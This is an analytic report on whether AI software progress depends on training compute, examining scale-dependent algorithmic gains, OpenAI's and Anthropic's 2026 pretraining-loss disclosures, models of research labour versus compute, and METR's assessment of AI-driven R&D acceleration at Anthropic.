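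### Why the result may not hold at the frontier

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the headline figures rely on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, and frontier runs of 10^25 FLOP or more are even further from the measured range. Over that distance, a small error in the exponents produces a very large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that they dominate is better supported than the estimate of the total.

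The slope of the LSTM line is also uncertain. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for SGD, an older training method that specialists long thought was much worse for Transformers than it turned out to be.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments leave out data and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues found that design changes brought only modest gains in small models. This fits Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than model recipes, but their finding also means that better data has improved small models a good deal. Epoch AI adds that capabilities kept improving in the year before its February 2026 review, although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent designs do. Some data improvements may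 even become less useful with scale. Patel and Han suspected this of filtering, and Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

Nobody has published a clean measurement of how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. The gain may depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving sooner.

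Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much software gains depend on scale. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, with one estimating 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP.

The case that software gains depend on larger training runs is fairly strong for model design in pretraining, but weak for the data work and reinforcement learning that now take up much of the labs' effort.

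### Which methods help without more compute

In May 2025, Epoch AI published a guest article on experiments by XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. The researchers sorted well-known software improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every size, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large models. They added five of them to a small version of GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and counted the training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

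| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

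FlashAttention helps more than the table shows. It leaves the number of operations about the same but makes better use of the chip's memory. It cut training time by about a fifth for the smaller model and about a third for the larger one.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that developers could keep improving models even if their supply of compute were frozen. The 3.5× gain in the smaller model supports this, but the same three methods gave only 1.8× in a model about twice the size. The gain isn't constant by the parallel-lines test, and a frontier lab might get much less from these methods.

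The evidence on the compute-dependent methods is thinner. Neither method shows a gain over the unmodified model in the table, so the experiment shows only that their penalty shrinks as the model grows. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent, because both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the paper's own definition should have given a gain of at least 1. The large gains that Sanderson and colleagues attribute to compute-dependent methods, such as 20× to 50× for the Transformer, come from other researchers' papers, and their own comparison of two model sizes is too narrow to confirm them.

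The guest article nevertheless attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent methods. Because labs need large runs to find and check such methods, it concludes that chip restrictions would slow progress but not stop it. That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies much more on the history of the Transformer than on the new experiments.

### How much a lab's own figures overstate progress

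Even if scale-dependence is common, it may not distort the figures that labs calculate for themselves. Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, argues this in a November post, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway software progress without more chips, but the same reasoning applies to any limit on compute. The numbers in the example are invented.

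Suppose a mixture-of-experts design gives a gain of 1.1× in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4× in a run of 10^25. If runs grow that much after the discovery, an analyst looking back will credit the discovery with the full 4×, even though most of that gain came from the extra chips.

A lab probably compares each new model with a recent one instead. Say it trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the usual calculation gives

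10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3×

To find the gain at constant compute, the lab would train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5× and the usual calculation was too high by a third.

The overstatement shrinks if the lab measures more often, because its runs grow less between comparisons. If the improvements in this example arrive evenly through the year and the lab compares its methods every three months, the overstatement falls from 33% to about 7%. Each comparison also starts from the methods in use at the time, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM never counts as new progress.

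The arithmetic is sound, but Davidson is guessing at how labs measure software gains, so the true correction could be larger or smaller than in the example. Most public estimates compare models many years apart, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

The argument also leaves open whether the lab would have found its 2026 methods without larger runs. Forethought suggests that larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to spot, because their advantage over a well-tuned older method is bigger. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the possibility that labs found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that with a fixed supply of chips they might have looked for and found different ones. This is hard to settle from the historical record, since compute has grown throughout the period.

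### What labs could publish

Labs could answer much of the question by publishing the comparison that Davidson describes, with new methods trained at the old scale. It would be even better for a lab to train models with its recipe from each of the past few years, running each recipe at several sizes up to about 10^25 FLOP, and report the loss and the scores on a fixed set of tasks. If the gain from one year's recipe to the next were the same at every size, a freeze on the size of runs would not reduce the value of the methods already found. If the gain disappeared in the smaller runs, much of it would depend on chips. The lab could publish only the efficiency ratios and keep the recipes secret.

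Cunningham and colleagues also ask labs for the training compute of models released since 2024. Such data could be very valuable. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) simulated whether software progress could sustain its own acceleration with fixed compute and human labour, and found that it did in 49% of cases. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other parameters combined.

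A grid that covered only pretraining would leave out much of what labs now do. To separate the causes of software gains, a lab would also have to run the recipes on the same data, then run them again with each year's post-training added, counting the compute that post-training uses.

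## Reading the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic released internal measurements in late 2026, but neither published a comparison of recipes at several sizes. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and an upper limit on the training compute of most Claude models released that year. These are the best public figures on recent frontier training runs, but separating the effects of chips and software requires both the loss and the compute of the same models, and neither lab gave both.

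### What pretraining loss shows and misses

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The analyst looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm, and repeats this for every token in a test text:

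loss = average of −log(probability of the correct next token)

The result is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was e^(−0.91), or about 40%. At a loss of 0.76, that mean is about 47%.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that labs' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a very good predictor of text. Loss directly measures how well a model predicts text. It also summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike benchmarks, doesn't hit a ceiling.

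But according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss does not measure the effects of post-training, or what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers, since chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss.

The number also depends on the test text. A model has an advantage if its training data resembles that text, which is why Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores instead of loss. If the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

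### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki measured 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, about 0.91. The loss then stayed almost flat for nearly three years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss fell quickly in 2026, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November, as 机器之心 reported.

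Two days after the curve was published, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines joined at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

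The factor of seven is uncertain because the earlier slope is close to zero, so a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. METR's range is roughly four to ten. The break also looks sharper because OpenAI was partly making up for earlier slow progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.04 a year.

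### Larger runs, better software or a measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. He also mentions a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the figures may not correct for. The change could have hidden some progress in 2023 and 2024, but it came too early to have caused the break in 2026.

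Testing on code is a more serious worry. If OpenAI put more or better code into its training data, loss on this test would fall faster than loss on other text. The improvement would be real, but it would exaggerate the progress in pretraining as a whole. Kaplan adds that a lab can change the loss without much effect on the finished model, for example by altering how the learning rate falls at the end of training. A lab could also distort a curve this way by accident.

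Larger runs and better software are even harder to tell apart. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and without it a given fall in loss can stand for very different amounts of effective compute. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. Suppose, for illustration, that the scaling exponent α is 0.09, close to the value that Gundlach and colleagues found for small Transformers. The increase in effective compute then depends on how much of the loss is irreducible:

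- if none of it is, (0.904 / 0.761)^(1/0.09) ≈ 7×
- if 0.5 of it is, (0.404 / 0.261)^(1/0.09) ≈ 130×

OpenAI's total computing power grew about 16-fold over 2024 and 2025. A larger run could therefore account for the first figure without better software, but the second would almost certainly need better software too. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer to the truth.

The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a mixture of the two. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept making ordinary progress and its supply of chips kept growing. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of research and its unused capacity at the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together.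 Spud appeared in about March 2026, close to METR's break. Outsiders think a large run takes three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 also leave time for another one.

gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. It is a good explanation, since it accounts for both the long flat stretch and the timing of the drop. It also implies that part of the acceleration is temporary, because a lab can use up a backlog only once. The unreleased model's further fall of 0.029 doesn't settle the matter, as it is only about two months of progress at the faster rate.

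Another reason for caution is that capability gains did not speed up in 2026 as much as the improvement in loss did. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For example, the gains from long reasoning may have grown very quickly in 2024 and 2025, while loss stood still, and more slowly once loss began to fall, so that capability rose at a steady rate throughout. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

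Pachocki's data are therefore enough to reject the view that pretraining had stopped improving, at least for code, and to rule out the 2024 tokeniser change as the cause of the break. They cannot show how much of the improvement came from chips.

### Anthropic's curve and the paired examples

Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The rate of decline roughly doubled, from about 0.020 a year before April 2026 to 0.043 a year afterwards. Because Anthropic used a different test set and saw the same kind of change, a simple measurement error is less likely to explain OpenAI's result. However, both labs tested on code, so improvements in their code data could explain both changes.

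Each lab measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports from Kaplan's post. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 don't show which model predicts text better. Comparing slopes can also mislead, because loss has less room to fall on a test text that is easier to predict. It is safer to compare each lab's slope with its own earlier slope. By that measure, OpenAI's acceleration was much larger than Anthropic's, although it started from an unusually flat curve.

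Kaplan's main evidence against relying on loss is a set of models whose loss and capability do not move together. The capability scores below come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss on its own lab's test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
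| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The three Sonnet models had the same loss, but their scores rose by more than ten points over eight months. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Post-training explains most of these differences.

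Loss still matters. GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than GPT-4o, scored ten points higher in the same table, and neither is a reasoning model. Loss is therefore a useful guide to capability among models with similar post-training, but a poor one when post-training differs. Small AECI gaps between the two companies' models mean little, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

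### Most Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan also stated that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, making training compute a much worse guide to capability than loss. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier, and many took considerably less. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same statement on social media. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he clarified there that the figure includes post-training. This matters because a lab could otherwise report a small pretraining run and leave out a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

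The disclosure is evidence that software improved. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 almost certainly scored above o3's 149, since o3 came out in 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 137, and its training compute was about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by the lower of the two public estimates. If that estimate is right, Anthropic produced a stronger model with at most half the compute. The gain includes better post-training as well as better pretraining.

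However, "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, and each small model counts as much as a large one. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of frontier training runs on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5. On this reading, the models below 10^26 FLOP are earlier versions of Opus, which were at the frontier when they were released but not by the end of the year. Anthropic gave no compute totals for individual models, so outsiders cannot check this.

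Nesov revised some estimates downwards. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP on about 50,000 H100s, but now thinks half as many chips is more likely. Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and pretraining improvements from 2026 could, by Nesov's estimate, cut the compute needed for the same result to a third, or about 10^26 FLOP. The model that Anthropic planned to start training in January 2027 might use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These figures depend on other guesses, such as the profit margin on each model, but they show how Kaplan's statement could be true while Anthropic's largest runs kept growing.

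A FLOP total also isn't enough to work out how long the chips ran, because chips process 8-bit and 16-bit numbers at different speeds. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Anthropic did not specify which kind it was counting, so its total could correspond to quite different amounts of chip time.

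Distillation, in which a lab trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, further complicates the count. The smaller model's total does not normally include the compute used to produce the stronger model. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly in this way, with a Mythos model as the teacher. If so, a run below 10^26 FLOP could depend on another run well above that figure, and a developer without access to the larger model could not achieve the same result with as little compute.

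In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that this may rule out only a faster trend, not a single jump in the size of training runs when Anthropic introduced Mythos.

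### What each lab had to gain

OpenAI's curve makes its recent pretraining look very fast, and Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits based partly on the measure that OpenAI chose to publish. Kaplan's reply also favors Anthropic, because it presents the company as an efficient developer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data. Anthropic had also just postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, so it had a direct interest in whether a limit on loss would apply to that model.

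Both disclosures also had drawbacks for the labs. Pachocki wrote that the curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and McCandlish acknowledged a similar drawback for Anthropic. McCandlish also expects a lower legal threshold, which Anthropic supports, to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The labs therefore had little reason to publish these numbers unless they thought them broadly right. Their interpretations deserve more suspicion. For example, Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress dominated rests on compute totals that only Anthropic can see.

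### Final training runs and total compute

Anthropic's disclosure shows that a lab could advance the frontier in 2026 without a final training run of 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan also argues that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that size in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. This forecast is plausible if software keeps improving at its recent pace, but Anthropic's own largest models may already be exceptions.

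Kaplan nevertheless described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and McCandlish called it essential. This is consistent with the preceding point, because labs need large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Ten thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each use ten times as much compute as one run of 10^26 FLOP, but none would count as a large training run.

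A single run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 3% to 14% of Anthropic's estimated R&D compute spending in 2025, depending on chip prices and utilisation. The final runs for the many models Anthropic released in 2026 add up to more than this, but most were below the ceiling, and the research budget has probably grown.

A lab could keep its final runs the same size for years while buying many times more chips for research. If it lost half of those research chips, it could still complete every planned final run, and the damage would appear only later, when its software improved more slowly.

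## Judging whether research is limited by computing power or by people

How much a lab would suffer from losing half its research chips depends on whether it has more good experiments than its chips can run. Arguments over whether talent or compute is the bottleneck are mostly about this research, which produces the software gains later used in a final training run.

### The case for people

Pay is the most visible evidence that good researchers are scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, and for a lab of that size, the bonus is worth paying if one researcher makes the chips a third of a percent more productive. Some of the bonus probably reflects rivalry, though,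 because a researcher hired from a competitor also brings knowledge of its methods.

Labs can't easily fix the shortage by hiring. New staff need managers and time to learn a lab's systems, and few people have worked on a frontier training run. Small teams have also made some of the biggest advances. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, had eight authors, and the final training run for its largest model took three and a half days on eight chips.

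Companies that had plenty of chips but got less out of them are even better evidence. Examples include Meta with Llama 3.1 405B, xAI with Grok 3, and OpenAI during the pretraining problems that gw described. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents out some of its data-centre capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google. If xAI had lacked only chips, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep that capacity, although renting it out may have paid better.

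These examples show that labs differ a lot in what they achieve with the same chips, but not that a talented team can do without chips.

### Why ideas need chips

Researchers seldom know in advance which ideas will work. Epoch AI points out that a frontier lab has many plausible directions to explore, so it must spend heavily on experiments to find the good ones. If some improvements depend on scale, the lab also can't do all its testing on small models. A researcher with constant use of 2,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs the lab about $35 million a year in computing alone, far more than almost any salary.

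OpenAI's spending shows a similar imbalance. According to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, in 2024 it spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. The Information put salaries at about $700 million. Most of the compute labelled "training" also went to research rather than final runs. Final runs took less than a tenth of the R&D compute, which leaves about $4.5 billion for experiments and other research, more than six times the salary bill. The salary figure excludes company shares, which make up much of a researcher's pay, so the true ratio is lower.

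As the companies have grown, they have changed how they divide compute between research and customers. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025, although the amount spent on R&D rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic put about 60% into R&D in 2025. Both companies are now spending far more on compute. OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, and Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

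Whether the next dollar should also go on chips depends on how well people and chips can replace each other in research.

### Two models of research

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labour, R is research compute, and software progress is the speed at which software efficiency grows. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function. Ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress (10^0.55), and ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times. Each further increase in one input helps less than the last, but progress has no upper limit.

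A CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", can represent inputs that are harder to exchange. With equal weights it is

software progress ∝ (½ L^ρ + ½ R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well one input replaces the other. A value of 0 gives a Cobb–Douglas function, and negative values make the inputs complements. If ρ is −1 and both inputs start at 1, progress equals 2 / (1/L + 1/R). Multiplying labour by ten then gives 2 / 1.1, or about 1.8 times the progress. Unlimited labour removes the 1/L term and only doubles progress.

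| Change in inputs | Progress, Cobb–Douglas | Progress, CES with ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× labour | 3.5× | 1.8× |
| 100× labour | 12.6× | 1.98× |
| 10× research compute | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 10× both | 10× | 10× |
| Half the research compute | 0.73× | 0.67× |
| 10× labour, half the research compute | 2.6× | 0.95× |

The two models give nearly the same prediction for a lab that loses half its research compute and changes nothing else. But if labour also grows tenfold, progress more than doubles in one model and slows slightly in the other. A regulator therefore needs to know which model is more accurate to judge whether limits on research compute would offset AI assistance.

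Both describe only the immediate effect. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need more labour and compute to keep software improving at the same rate.

A gain in labour also produces a smaller gain in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading lab 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to software, and some of the progress comes from larger training runs.

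### Attempts to find the right model

Whitfill and Wu collected data on the compute and labour that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek bought. The data go back to 2014 for DeepMind and end in 2024 for all four labs. They tested how the ratio of compute to labour changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

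They got opposite answers depending on how they measured research compute. When they measured it in total operations, σ was 2.58, which would mean people and chips can easily replace each other. When they measured it by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but the estimate was well within the margin of error of zero, and at zero, more labour adds nothing without more experiments.

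The difference comes from the growth of frontier models. If a lab's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, the lab has ten times the compute for research but can't run any more near-frontier experiments, because each one also takes ten times the compute. Better algorithms don't change this, because they make the experiments and the frontier run more efficient by the same factor.

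Whitfill and Wu lean towards the version with near-frontier experiments and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck. However, they had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they multiplied training compute by a fixed ratio taken from OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments hardly changed, and they acknowledge that it could make their preferred estimate badly wrong. The method also assumes that labs bought compute at market prices, which is doubtful when some of it came through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Their main contribution is showing how much the answer depends on the size of experiment that researchers need.

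In a 2025 article on compute bottlenecks, Davidson disputes the idea of a low, fixed ceiling. Estimates of strong complementarity come largely from other industries, such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to equipment varies much less than it would if AI multiplied research labour a thousandfold. A lab with abundant labour could also change how it works, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully, learning more from small models and stopping unpromising runs early.

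The CES formula supports Davidson's caution, because its ceiling is very sensitive to ρ:

| ρ | Progress with 10× labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 2.3× | 4× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 32× |

At ρ = −0.2, ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the progress, close to the 3.2 times given by a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights. A lab could therefore gain a great deal from AI assistance for years before anyone could tell whether the gains had a ceiling. Davidson makes a good case that any ceiling is higher than twofold, but not that there is no ceiling.

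Peter Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap as low as the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

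This is good evidence that people can invent useful methods with few chips. But half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the gain, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual changes to the Transformer were minor. Researchers also publish little about failed experiments, or about the large runs in which a lab later checks whether a method is safe to use at scale. And the compute used for the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year, so estimates based on past research may understate how much compute future research will need.

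### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic may provide a natural test of these models, because AI may have suddenly multiplied research labour there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models.

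METR's main measure was Anthropic's capability index, AECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true figure were about 1.3 or 3.

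The result depends partly on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these models rule out the possibility that capability jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Public models alone would leave that possibility open. The size of the speed-up surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

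*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is still a judgement, but it deserves some weight because METR saw far more than anyone else outside the company.

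A small experiment gives more direct evidence that better AI speeds up research labour. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing for this task, but much of a lab's research lacks the clear measure of success that this task had.

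### How much more labour the result implies

If AI doubled the speed of overall progress while training compute kept growing as before, software progress must have more than doubled, because all the extra growth would have to come from software. If software had previously provided 56% of the growth in effective compute, as in the Rosetta Stone estimate, it would have to improve 1 + 1/0.56, or about 2.8, times as fast.

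Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, follows similar reasoning and allows for a two- to threefold rise in software progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas function and only labour grows, labour must grow by the square of that rise, or four- to ninefold, to produce it. With Greenblatt's exponents, the required growth in labour is about 3.5- to 7.4-fold. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold, because months of faster research have already used up the easier ideas.

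Anthropic staff informally reported a similar gain of about 12 times, but such gains are easy to misjudge. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without any AI. The post describes even that gain as very unlikely with the models of the time.

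The strong-complements model fits METR's central estimate badly. With ρ = −1, no amount of labour can raise software progress 2.8-fold if research compute only continues on its earlier trend. Either labour and compute can substitute for each other more easily than the model assumes, or Anthropic's research compute also grew faster than before.

The conclusion is less secure if the acceleration was smaller. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast. An acceleration of that size would require software progress to rise about 1.7-fold, which is possible with six times the labour even in the strong-complements model. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

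### Whether research compute explains the speed-up

Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI credit for the effects of more research chips. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and a sensible lab will want about K times as many research chips. In Greenblatt's formula, labour then contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and compute contributes 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% unexplained.

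METR says that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Tadepalli notes that this possibility remains open because research chips are separate. Some of METR's interviews also support the idea. Employees described trying many more ideas at once, and one said that code was no longer a bottleneck but ideas and compute still were.

The 44% figure depends on how easily Anthropic could obtain more research compute. Tadepalli assumes each additional chip costs the same as the last. In practice, a lab must buy scarce chips or take them from customers and training runs, so the cost probably rises. If the cost per chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, the lab would buy much less, and AI's share of the combined gain would be 80% instead of 55%. Tadepalli thinks costs this steep are unlikely and would be surprised if Anthropic had failed to move chips to research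 within a year.

Public spending figures give this assumption little support. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and that spending had been growing about 4× a year. At that pace it would have reached about $32 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Actual spending was close to $40 billion a year, about a quarter more. If research compute was also a quarter above its earlier path, the extra compute explains only about a tenth of a 2.8-fold rise in software progress.

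Anthropic could have moved some chips from customers to research, but not nearly enough to double its research compute relative to the earlier path. R&D already took about 60% of its compute spending in 2025, so doubling it would have left almost nothing for customers. Customer demand was also rising fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Anthropic's revenue growth at about 10× a year.

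This check is rough because spending is not the same as computing operations, the 2025 figures are outside estimates, and Anthropic's compute growth might have slowed if AI had not made research more productive. Tadepalli is right that METR's public evidence does not separate the effect of AI from that of research compute, but a 36% share for compute is probably too high.

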